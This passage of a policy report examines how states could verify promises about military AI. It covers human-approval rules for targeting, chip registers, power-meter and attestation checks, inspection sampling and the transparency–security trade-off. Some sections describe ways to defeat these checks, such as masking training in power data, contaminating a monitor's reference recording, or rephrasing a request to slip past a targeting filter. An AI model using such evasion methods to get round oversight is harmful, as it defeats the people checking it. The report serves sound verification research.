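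The ICRC's proposals are meant to protect people, but they would also make compliance easier to check. The naval gun would still be allowed because it shoots at missiles. Testers could place a heated dummy in front of a weapon to see whether it attacks. After a strike, outsiders can photograph the wreck and tell whether it was a bus or a tank. But the attacker could claim that a human chose the bus, in which case the restriction would not apply. A software change could also turn an anti-tank drone into one that attacks people, so passing a test would be weak evidence of what the same drone would do a month later.

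Russia opposes any new prohibition, arguing that existing law already covers these weapons and that the weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States and Israel have also resisted binding rules, and in September both objected to a clause that prohibited using an autonomous weapon whose effects the attacker could not anticipate and limit. Israel said that the law requires reasonable efforts based on the information available before an attack, because the unexpected is common in battle. The United States considered the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the text without complaint and only restated existing duties.

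Armies can accept rules of conduct without scrapping equipment. Such rules also suit a technology with many harmless uses, because they don't restrict applications such as translation and fuel planning. But a rule requiring commanders to exercise judgement is the hardest kind to check, which gives governments that want few constraints good reason to prefer it. Austria and six other countries proposed in November to negotiate a rulebook that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including a majority of the convention's parties.

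### The wording that could best be checked

Some of the clauses on human control that the Geneva negotiators deleted would have been easier to check than the ones they kept, though no wording about human control can be as easy to check as the Antarctic ban on nuclear explosions. One deleted clause would have limited how many attacks an autonomous weapon may carry out on its own. Another would have prevented a weapon in operation from substantially changing its targets or mission without human approval. An investigator could check the first by counting attacks and the second by comparing the order with what the weapon struck.

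A promise built on these clauses might read: *no weapon shall attack a target unless an identified person has approved that target, and the state shall record each approval before the attack and preserve the record*. This bans an act and requires the state to keep evidence. A strike without a matching record would itself be a breach, just as a state breaks the Antarctic notice rule by sending a soldier it has not declared. An investigator would not have to decide whether the officer who approved the strike had thought hard enough.

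The wording needs a definition of a target, and the chair's September statement supplies part of one. The chair distinguished a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning an attack, such as a particular formation, from a category within which the weapon selects its own targets. Under the proposed promise, an officer could approve an attack on the six tanks parked beside a certain bridge, but not an attack on "any tank north of the river". The rule would also need an exception for defences against incoming missiles, which states would try to widen.

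Officers in the army with the single model could follow this promise. They could keep using the model for all four jobs, including the list of proposed targets, as long as a person approved each target and the approval was on file before any strike began. The promise would not stop a tired officer from approving whatever the model suggested. Nuclear weapons would need a stricter version, in which no launcher can fire unless a person works a control by hand. Finding that a record was missing would be of little use after a nuclear launch.

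## Checking a promise about AI: declarations, outside observation and inspection

A government checking another's promise about military AI has to find out the amount, kind or purpose of the other's computing. At the army headquarters that uses one model for four jobs, the amount is the number of chips at work and the hours they run. The kind includes which model is running and whether the work is *training*, which produces a new model, or *inference*, which runs a finished one. The purpose is what the model is used for, such as reading a mayor's letter or picking targets. Promises about military AI mostly concern purpose, but engineers have made most of their progress on measuring amount and kind.

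Most proposals start from *compute*, the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. This capacity comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Software and data are easy to copy and hide, but chips are physical objects that must be manufactured, sold and installed.

Inspectors told the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent test.

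Two reports from July 2025 describe what could take its place. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules on data-centre computing are unverifiable today but would become verifiable with five years of serious effort. They rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable to a "very limited" extent now and a "limited" extent after the same five years. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of checks: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Their claims cover only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. One of their example rules limits advanced models specialised for military purposes, but they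 warn that small AI systems may often be enough for a narrow military task.

### Declaring data centres, chips and customers

An AI register would list each large data centre's owner and location and the number and type of its chips, much as parties to the Antarctic Treaty give notice of their stations. A chip register could support it. The manufacturer would give every advanced chip an identity number, and each owner would report when it bought, moved, sold or scrapped the chip.

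*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms and calls chip registers "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and that only three firms make the fast memory those chips need. Registrars could therefore start at a handful of factories instead of searching for chips around the world.

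A verifier can also check roughly where a chip is. Servers at known places send it a coded message that only that chip can answer, and they time the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels 3,000 kilometres in that time and the signal must go both ways. Using several servers narrows the area. Ansari cites an estimate that such a network would cost less than $1 million over several years and rates the software version as near-term.

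A complete register would show the most computing a country could do, but not what kind of computing it did or for what purpose. To address purpose, governments could add advance notice of military customers, modelled on the Antarctic rule about soldiers and military equipment. Before an army rented capacity in a listed data centre, its government would tell the other parties which unit was renting, from which company and how many chips.

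Cloud companies could collect this information under "know-your-customer" rules like those that banks follow. A 2023 American executive order required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A customer can evade such rules by splitting its work among several companies. Even an accurate notice would allow only the actor test, so a fuel planner and a targeting team would both appear as "army". The notice would still help inspectors decide where to look, and omitting a military customer would itself be a breach.

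The declarations that governments already require would not be enough to check a promise not to weaponize AI. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a companion study of checks on AI after training, notes that this threshold and its American and British counterparts do not cover inference. An army that uses a finished model to list targets is doing inference, so a register for military AI would have to count chips and customers as well as training runs. The figures companies already report are also unconfirmed, because none of these governments has an independent technical way to check them.

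### Watching from outside

Cooling equipment is the main sign of a large data centre in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten compare sites by how many of Nvidia's H100 AI chips they hold, or the equivalent in other chips. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, and removing the resulting heat takes rows of cooling towers or large chillers. The building that houses them may cover only 2,000 square metres, and ordinary buildings of that size rarely have cooling towers. In one test, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

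A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks like any other from the air. An army might need only a hundred chips to run a model for its headquarters, and could put the container on a base full of containers.

Electricity records have a similar problem. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out on the grid, but it could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. A load of 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 chips, could belong to any of millions of mid-sized businesses. A foreign government can also usually get these records only if the utility cooperates.

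Chip sales give the best overall picture of how much AI hardware exists. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Ownership doesn't show where the chips are, though, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of them.

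All these methods are in use today, and a state can study satellite images and sales data without asking anyone's permission. The methods show how much computing power large sites have, but none can show what a chip is doing.

### What a power meter can add

With the owner's consent, a verifier could clamp its own meter to the power cable that supplies a data centre. The readings would then not pass through any equipment the operator controls.

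Such a meter can help identify the kind of computing. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, wrote software that tracks this rhythm even as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, and needed only two readings a second.

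They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. This hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, an operator hiding the rhythm also needed 93% to 267% more compute to get an equally good model. These results come from simulated data centres. The software would also flag other machines with a similar cycle.

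For military AI, the method could help verify a promise not to train new models at a certain site. It would not help with the headquarters, which runs a model that has already been trained, because the detector would detect no training there regardless of what the officers asked the model.

A meter is worse at measuring the amount of computing, because an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the chip's voltage, the format of the numbers and even their values, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same three researchers calculate how much hidden work the energy reading could conceal:

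hidden operations = (D × (h − l) + E) / m

D is the number of declared operations, each of which might use between l and h units of energy. E is the uncertainty in the energy used for cooling and other overheads, and m is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that use between 1.0 and 1.5 units each, the overheads are uncertain by 10 units, and a hidden operation uses at least 0.8 units. The operator could hide up to (100 × 0.5 + 10) / 0.8 = 75 operations without exceeding the highest energy reading that honest work might produce. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

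On Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper bound on hidden work was 116% of what the machine could have done in that period in its declared number format. The bound can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. A schedule that the researchers built to cheat the meter hid at least 41% of capacity. The bound falls to 5.9% if the verifier may also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and other restrictions apply. In a data centre of 10,000 chips, that would still allow hidden work equal to the output of about 590 chips, probably more than enough for a targeting team.

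Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) comes with a public set of five-second recordings of the current a chip draws, 930 of ordinary work and 680 of disguised work. Software trained on such recordings distinguished AI training from other work with 97% accuracy, but one disguise cut its detection rate to between 48% and 88% until the researchers added a further test.

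Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the permitted work and flagged anything that did not resemble it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) had described this approach. On a single chip, Kimpson's monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

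An operator can defeat this monitor by secretly running training while the verifier makes the reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work in the sample that sets the alarm level, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, though an estimate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

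### Visiting a sample of sites

Ansari rates site visits as deployable today. Inspectors can count the chips, compare their numbers with the register, trace the cables and check that nobody has moved the meters. This confirms how much equipment is there, but the racks look the same whatever is running on them.

Inspectors also cannot visit every site. Suppose there are 40 declared data centres, two of them in breach, and inspectors visit 10 chosen at random. The probability that both sites in breach are among the 30 they don't visit is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56%. They therefore have a 44% chance of visiting at least one.

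Inspectors might see the offending servers and not recognise the breach. Suppose they recognise a breach on half of their visits to an offender. They have a 38.5% chance of visiting exactly one offender and a 5.8% chance of visiting both. If they visit both, they have a 75% chance of recognising at least one breach. The overall chance of detection is therefore 0.385 × 0.5 + 0.058 × 0.75, or about 24%.

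More visits or better methods would improve detection. Twenty visits by inspectors who recognise half of the breaches they encounter catch an offender 44% of the time, the same as ten visits by inspectors who recognise every one. Repeating the inspections would also help. If inspectors drew a fresh sample of ten every year and the breaches continued, the chance of detection would reach 74% after five years, even if they recognised only half of the breaches.

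That last figure suits a missile base, which stays where it is, better than a data centre, where a computing job may finish within hours and leave the chips free for harmless work. Inspectors who arrive after the job has finished can learn about it only from records.

### Searching the usage records

To bill customers, cloud companies already record the number and type of chips each one uses, how long they use them and the amount of network traffic. Ansari rates these records as usable now. They show the amount of computing and often its kind. Metering can't show the purpose of the computing, but the requests and answers may, if the company also keeps them.

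A data centre's job records are too numerous for people to read, so software would have to search them. Suppose there are a million records, 100 of them for prohibited targeting jobs, and the software flags 90% of the prohibited jobs and 1% of the permitted ones. It would flag 90 prohibited jobs and 9,999 permitted ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alarms would be correct.

A government that treated each alarm as a suspected breach would make nearly ten thousand false accusations. The search is still useful as a first step because it cuts a million records to about ten thousand and keeps most of the prohibited jobs. A second test with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged records, would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, and people could read those records in a few days.

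This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both search for words such as "strike" and "target", both will wrongly flag a newspaper's summary of the war and a shop's sales plan, and miss the intelligence summary about the general in the farmhouse, which contains neither word.

The operator also keeps the records and could alter them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari finds that 15 of 20 mechanisms for overseeing inference rest on technology already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. These are largely one person's judgements, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. The conclusion about states is still plausible, because a company's abuse controls depend on the company wanting to catch abusers, and an army that runs its own servers would have to report its own misuse.

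### Hardware that attests to what it ran

Some processors can produce signed evidence of the program they ran, a procedure called *remote attestation*. It relies on a *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the steps. The operator loads a published program into a protected area of the processor, which even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware calculates a hash of the program. When the program finishes, the hardware adds a hash of the input and output and signs both hashes with a key from the hardware platform. The verifier confirms the signature, then checks that the program's hash matches the published version and that the other hash matches the input and output. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the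 Model* (2026), the verifier also checks for a one-time number, which prevents the operator from reusing an old signed report.

Attestation can identify the kind of computing exactly, down to the version of the model. It can also give some evidence of purpose if the program includes a guardrail, meaning a filter that refuses certain requests. A cloud company could prove that a filter against target selection was running when the model answered an army's question. The proof would not show that the filter was effective, and an officer might get past it by asking for "a list of vehicles by importance". The proof also would not cover computing done on other chips.

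Nvidia's H100 already has the hardware needed for attestation, which the industry developed to protect customers' data. In April 2026, Ansari thought that making attestation strong enough for treaties still required research, partly because it did not yet work across the many chips that a large training run needs. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated a method for inspecting each other's code and running it on private data without revealing the data. Harack thinks the method is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

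The signature also depends on trust in the company behind the chip. Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Nvidia had not given Washington a way to forge reports, and American inspectors would have to believe that Huawei had not given Beijing one. Harack and colleagues say nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip are easier for both sides to examine. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install these within months, while new features inside chips would take years to spread.

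### Re-running a sample of the work

One such device is a tap on every cable that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If the operator has changed that data, it no longer matches the hash.

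Harack and colleagues propose sending the data to a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard together. The verifier's software would examine the data there and release only the result to the verifier. The verifier could also keep its tests secret, so the operator could not prepare for them.

Inside this facility, the software would re-run each job to confirm that the declared model produced the recorded answer. This is difficult because chips round numbers off, so the result can vary when the load on the server changes the order of the sums. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same question 1,000 times, with its random choices switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

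The proposed solution is for the operator and the verifier to use the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. Both computers then pick the same *token*, a word or piece of a word, more than 98% of the time. If the operator has secretly used a heavily compressed version of the model, the verifier can detect it from the mismatches within about 300 tokens. Checking is faster than generating because the verifier can process the whole recorded answer at once. The mathematical alternative, a *zero-knowledge proof* that the computation was correct, needs no re-running, but one system took about 44 minutes per token for a small model.

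Random sampling catches frequent lies more reliably than rare ones. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. If the operator has falsified the records of all 100 prohibited jobs among the million records, the same number of checks has only a 27% chance of finding one. The verifier would need about 30,000 checks to reach 95%.

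Re-running a job shows what kind of job it is, and the text of the request may show its purpose. But software that classifies the text would have the same trouble with false alarms as any search of records, and it could not detect what the officer did with the answer. The taps are meant to stop an operator from sending out the results of undeclared work, not from doing the work. They could also miss a drone that carries its own chip and model, because it need not send anything through a data centre.

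These methods are now in early trials. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) still listed tamper-proof and privacy-preserving hardware as future work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both failures and successes. Both efforts are far smaller than a working data centre with 100,000 chips.

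### Fixing approval records in time

Hashes would also suit the promise to record a named person's approval of every target before an attack. An army could otherwise write the approvals afterwards. To rule this out, it could send a neutral body a hash of each approval when an officer gives it, and the body would note the time. The hash would not reveal the target if the army first added a long random number to the record.

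If investigators later asked about a strike at 14:18, the army would have to produce an approval whose hash had arrived before the strike. It could not invent one afterwards, because the new record would not match any hash received by then. Nobody would have to classify a million jobs or look inside the model.

An army could cheat by submitting hashes for thousands of targets that no officer had considered and revealing only those it needed. To check for this, investigators could ask to see a random sample of the unused approvals. The method needs only ordinary computers and well-understood mathematics, so the technology would not delay an agreement.

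### Who would inspect

Past treaties suggest who could carry out these checks. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspect each other in 95% of the mechanisms, and an international institution supplies the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties with many parties, an international institution supplies the inspectors in 47.4% of the mechanisms.

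The percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in many-party treaties and 3 of 61 in two-party ones. The numbers are small, and several mechanisms often come from the same treaty, so one unusual agreement could shift the result. Still, the pattern makes practical sense, because two governments can arrange visits between themselves but a hundred would struggle to coordinate, and a neutral body's finding is harder to dismiss as politically motivated. But more than half of the mechanisms in many-party treaties had no such inspectors, and the Antarctic Treaty has worked without them.

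Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from rival states. Satellite observation followed the opposite pattern. All ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own monitoring tools, and all seven that forbid concealment from them, are in two-party treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that a multilateral AI treaty should include a promise not to obstruct such tools, which would be new.

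One proposal is for a purpose-built AI inspectorate, organised like the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud service use, as well as measurements volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a government asked. An unusual reading could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without a government's request, because governments rarely accuse a country with a powerful protector.

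Automatic triggers would allow inspections without anyone having to make an accusation, but the calculation about job records shows the risk of false alarms. If most alarms are false, most challenge inspections will find nothing, and governments will soon tire of admitting inspectors. To be workable, the system would need a second, independent test before inspectors were sent. Data on electricity use and chip exports would also mostly help find large undeclared sites, rather than declared sites that had started working for the military.

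Recruiting AI inspectors would also be hard. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI inspectors would have to revise their methods constantly, because AI capabilities change every six to 24 months.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already verifies that states do not divert civilian nuclear technology to military purposes. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines each of the agency's tools as a possible model for AI. Uranium has to leave the civilian stock before it can go into a bomb, so inspectors can check for diversion by weighing what remains. But a chip can switch from hospital work to military targeting without leaving the stock, so counting chips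 would not reveal the change.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume that an AI treaty would have many parties. The understanding between Trump and Xi has only two, and the historical record suggests that mutual inspection suits a two-party agreement. The United States and China could begin by admitting each other's inspectors and postpone creating an international body.

### Verdicts on the three mechanisms

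| Method | What it reveals | State of development in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register of data centres and chips | Amount, as an upper limit | Needs engineering, not research |
| Notice of military customers | Purpose, but only through the customer's identity | Needs agreement between governments and cloud companies |
| Satellite images and chip sales | Amount, at large sites | In use |
| Power meter at a data centre | Kind (training or not); amount only weakly | Simulations and tests on chips |
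| Site visit | Amount of equipment | Ready |
| Usage records | Amount and kind; sometimes purpose | In commercial use, but a state could falsify its own |
| Attestation | Kind, exactly; purpose only through a filter | In commercial use, but not proof against a great power |
| Re-running recorded work | Kind, exactly; purpose only as far as the text shows it | Early pilots |

The Antarctic system of declarations can be adapted to AI. Chips and data centres are at least as easy to list as polar stations, and notice of a military customer can work like notice of a military aircraft. Governments would have to file declarations more reliably than the parties to the Antarctic Treaty have.

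Outside observation fails as a check on military use because military AI has no equivalent of the large seabed structures that a passing ship might recognise. Governments should still use satellites and sales data to look for large data centres missing from the register.

*Inspection can be adapted to AI.* An Antarctic inspector can rule out a garrison by walking through a station, but an inspector in a data centre would learn little without the centre's records. The right of entry would have to include access to hashes, signed reports and a sample of past work, and inspectors would need a neutral place to examine them. Site visits could start as soon as governments agreed to them, but the technical checks need several more years before one great power could rely on them to verify another's promises.

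## What checking cannot settle: secrecy, incentives and suspected breaches

A government may refuse to admit inspectors even when they have a method that works. It may be breaking its promise or protecting unrelated secrets, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Rivals seldom agree to stop arms races, even though the races are expensive and both sides would often be better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the inspections needed to rule out secret cheating would reveal too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its radars and fuel tanks are, which would be useful in an attack. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

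Under the *transparency–security trade-off*, monitoring must make cheating risky without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather attack or rearm than keep the agreement. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they cannot make an agreement, even though both would have gained from it.

In their model, one state decides in each period whether to build a banned weapon in secret. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a deal can deter secret cheating if

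[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within the period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by not racing or fighting, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the cheater's gain from having the weapon, compared with being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the weapon appears or the other side detects the programme.

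With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 20, G = 100 and k = 2, the left side is 2 + 18τ and the right side is 8, so the chance of detection must be at least a third. If the weapon is worth twice as much (G = 200), the right side rises to 18 and the chance must be at least 89%. A state that can safely allow at most a 50% chance of detection could agree to give up the less valuable weapon but not the more valuable one.

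If inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, it could always allow enough of them, and the model predicts a deal however tempting the weapon was. The model also assumes no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman accept that frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to sustain, which matters for AI.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took this obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in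 2003.

States may also refuse inspections to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. They failed to limit air forces, partly because factories could quickly switch from airliners to bombers. Britain resisted the inspections such limits would have required, fearing they would expose its lack of strength, which the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". An army might likewise refuse to let inspectors examine its AI systems if they were worse than its rivals believed.

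The seabed negotiations fit the theory too. The American delegation argued publicly that entering structures in deep water was dangerous and unnecessary. Secret papers in *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense* (Ware, 1969) give another reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wrote that the United States had more installations on the seabed than any other country, while the Soviet Union probably had little or nothing to inspect. They feared that a right of inspection would put pressure on Washington to reveal where its devices were and what they did.

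This reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* warned Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, that the United States might ask for less inspection than the Russians would accept. The Chiefs opposed the whole treaty, so they had reason to collect arguments against it, but their worry about exposure was probably sincere, since these papers were confidential.

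### An Antarctic station and a classified network

Inspecting an Antarctic station reveals little that its owner wants to hide, because the treaty parties already share most of the science and the station is thousands of kilometres from the owner's defences.

A classified military network is close to the opposite case. To check that an officer approved every target, an inspector would read a log of targets and times. The log would also show which headquarters the army had found and how long it took to decide on a strike. An enemy who learned that the average was 40 minutes could move its launchers every half hour to avoid being hit. An inspection that found no breach might therefore still reveal information worth more to an enemy than the treaty.

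*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) finds the same difficulty in checking large training runs. Records that show whether a run stayed below a limit may also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A rival could store the records and learn more from them later with better software.

Limiting inspectors' access is the oldest way to protect secrets. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty instead provided for narrower inspections, with a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran similarly provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military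 bases.

For AI, this would mean opening commercial data centres to inspectors while keeping military headquarters closed. That could be enough to check a promise about training large models, because such training requires a large data centre. It would be little help in checking a promise about who approves a strike, because the evidence would be inside the headquarters.

The missile sensor gave a yes-or-no answer, and engineers would like checks on computing to do the same. Harack and colleagues would run such checks at their neutral data centre. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead describes a system that keeps confidential data, even in encrypted form, inside the monitored building and releases only information agreed in advance.

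Even yes-or-no answers reveal some information, and inspectors can combine them to learn more. If a state had 100,000 chips, an inspector who could choose each question based on the last answer could find the exact number in use with 17 questions, starting with "Are more than 50,000 chips in use?" The treaty would therefore have to specify the questions and how often inspectors may ask them. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what a monitor collected, kept and passed on. He cites work that reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but notes that nobody has shown a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

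These tests are least satisfactory when they find a problem. If the answer to "Did an officer approve every strike?" is no, the other government will want to know which strike and why. The army can say that a server failed, but it could support that explanation only by revealing the details the test was designed to keep secret.

A neutral inspector could see the details and report only whether the promise had been kept. Both governments would have to trust that the inspector would report a breach and that the other side's spies had not joined the inspection team. It is hard to assure them of the second after US intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on the Iraqi government in the 1990s.

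Someone must also decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. The talks failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar spiral over AI, in which fear of spying restricts access, the remaining uncertainty helps opponents of the treaty, and they demand more access. The missile talks show that governments can escape this spiral, since the United States reached agreement partly by asking for less access.

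### What a clean inspection leaves open

Finding one prohibited system proves a breach, but however many sites inspectors find clean, a prohibited system could still exist elsewhere. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetry among the main challenges of checking AI agreements.

*Undeclared computing* is the simplest gap. Even a register that accounted for 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would miss about 20,000, enough to supply two hundred headquarters with a hundred chips each.

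*Copied model weights* are harder to account for because copying leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors can confirm that an army has deleted a targeting model from a server, but they cannot confirm that nobody copied it the week before. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could in principle have watched every possible weapons site in Iraq, but a copied model does not need a weapons site and could sit unused on an ordinary disk for years.

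Inspectors also cannot rule out *later conversion*. A model used for its declared civilian purpose during an inspection could be used to list targets the next day.

The useful measure here is *breakout time*, the time a state needs to acquire a usable prohibited capability once it decides to stop complying. A declassified American study of Soviet arms control, published by the NRO, which runs US spy satellites, suggests that the expectation of being detected could be the main factor in Soviet decisions about whether a breakout was worth trying. Detection has to come early enough for the other side to respond, so *Verification methods for international AI agreements* defines early detection as detection before the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage.

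A state that broke a ban on seabed weapons would probably have needed years to build a missile base there. At a meeting of American officials in May 1968, one pointed out that a small research submarine had cost $60 million and that a working weapons system was still a long way off (Office of the Historian, *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*). A month later, the defence and arms control officials agreed that the United States would very probably detect a banned system before it was ready for use, according to Nitze (1968), *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Nitze)*. The military still disputed that detection would be timely enough.

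Officers who only want advice from a civilian model could convert it in minutes by typing a different request. Connecting it to drones would take longer, perhaps weeks or months, because engineers would need to build and test the links. If inspectors visit every 90 days and a conversion takes a week, the military could use the system for almost 12 weeks before the next visit.

Training a new large model leaves more time for a warning, because it occupies thousands of chips for months, but the warning must arrive before the run ends. Daley observes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it detects the run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

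### Whether the treaties held because nobody wanted to break them

The three Cold War treaties had generous breakout times and, as far as anyone knows, few or no serious breaches. A sceptic can explain this record without giving the checks any credit:

1. When the treaties were made, no party had plans for the activities they banned.
2. Other weapons could do the same military work better or more cheaply.
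3. The treaties left those other weapons alone.
4. Governments seldom used the checking procedures, and some had no procedure to use.
5. Weak demand therefore explains compliance, and checking does not.

The best evidence comes from the seabed. According to the 1968 paper that Nitze enclosed, American officials agreed that a seabed ban would not cover any weapon in current or projected Pentagon plans. They also agreed that most fixed seabed weapons would cost more than submarines or land-based missiles, both of which the treaty later allowed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk called putting nuclear weapons on the ocean floor a futile and very expensive exercise.

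The main objection, found in the same documents, is that the United States was interested in seabed weapons even though it had no plans for them. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described several designs under study, including missile tunnels and a vehicle that would crawl along the seabed. He thought the ocean floor could become a desirable place for American weapons within 20 years. Officials agreed that geography made such weapons more attractive to the United States than to the Soviet Union. The United States thus gave up a possible, though distant, advantage.

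The sceptic's case is weaker for space. *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter in a history of the ban on orbital bombs, says the US Air Force had a substantial ambition to control space. A policy paper published by the Office of the Historian recommended keeping weapons of mass destruction out of orbit only "so long as the USSR refrains" from deploying them. American restraint thus depended on Soviet restraint, which US tracking stations could at least partly observe.

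The Soviet Union was developing the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, which would send a warhead over the southern hemisphere to avoid American early-warning radars. The Space Review reports that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a test in November 1967, the month after the treaty took effect. The United States decided that the tests were lawful, reasoning that they had carried no nuclear weapons and that the ban covered weapons stationed in orbit in peacetime. This supports the sceptic on one point, since the treaty left room for a system that was close to the banned weapon and that the Soviet Union clearly wanted.

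For Antarctica the evidence is thinner, because American fears of Soviet nuclear weapons there do not show that Moscow planned to deploy any.

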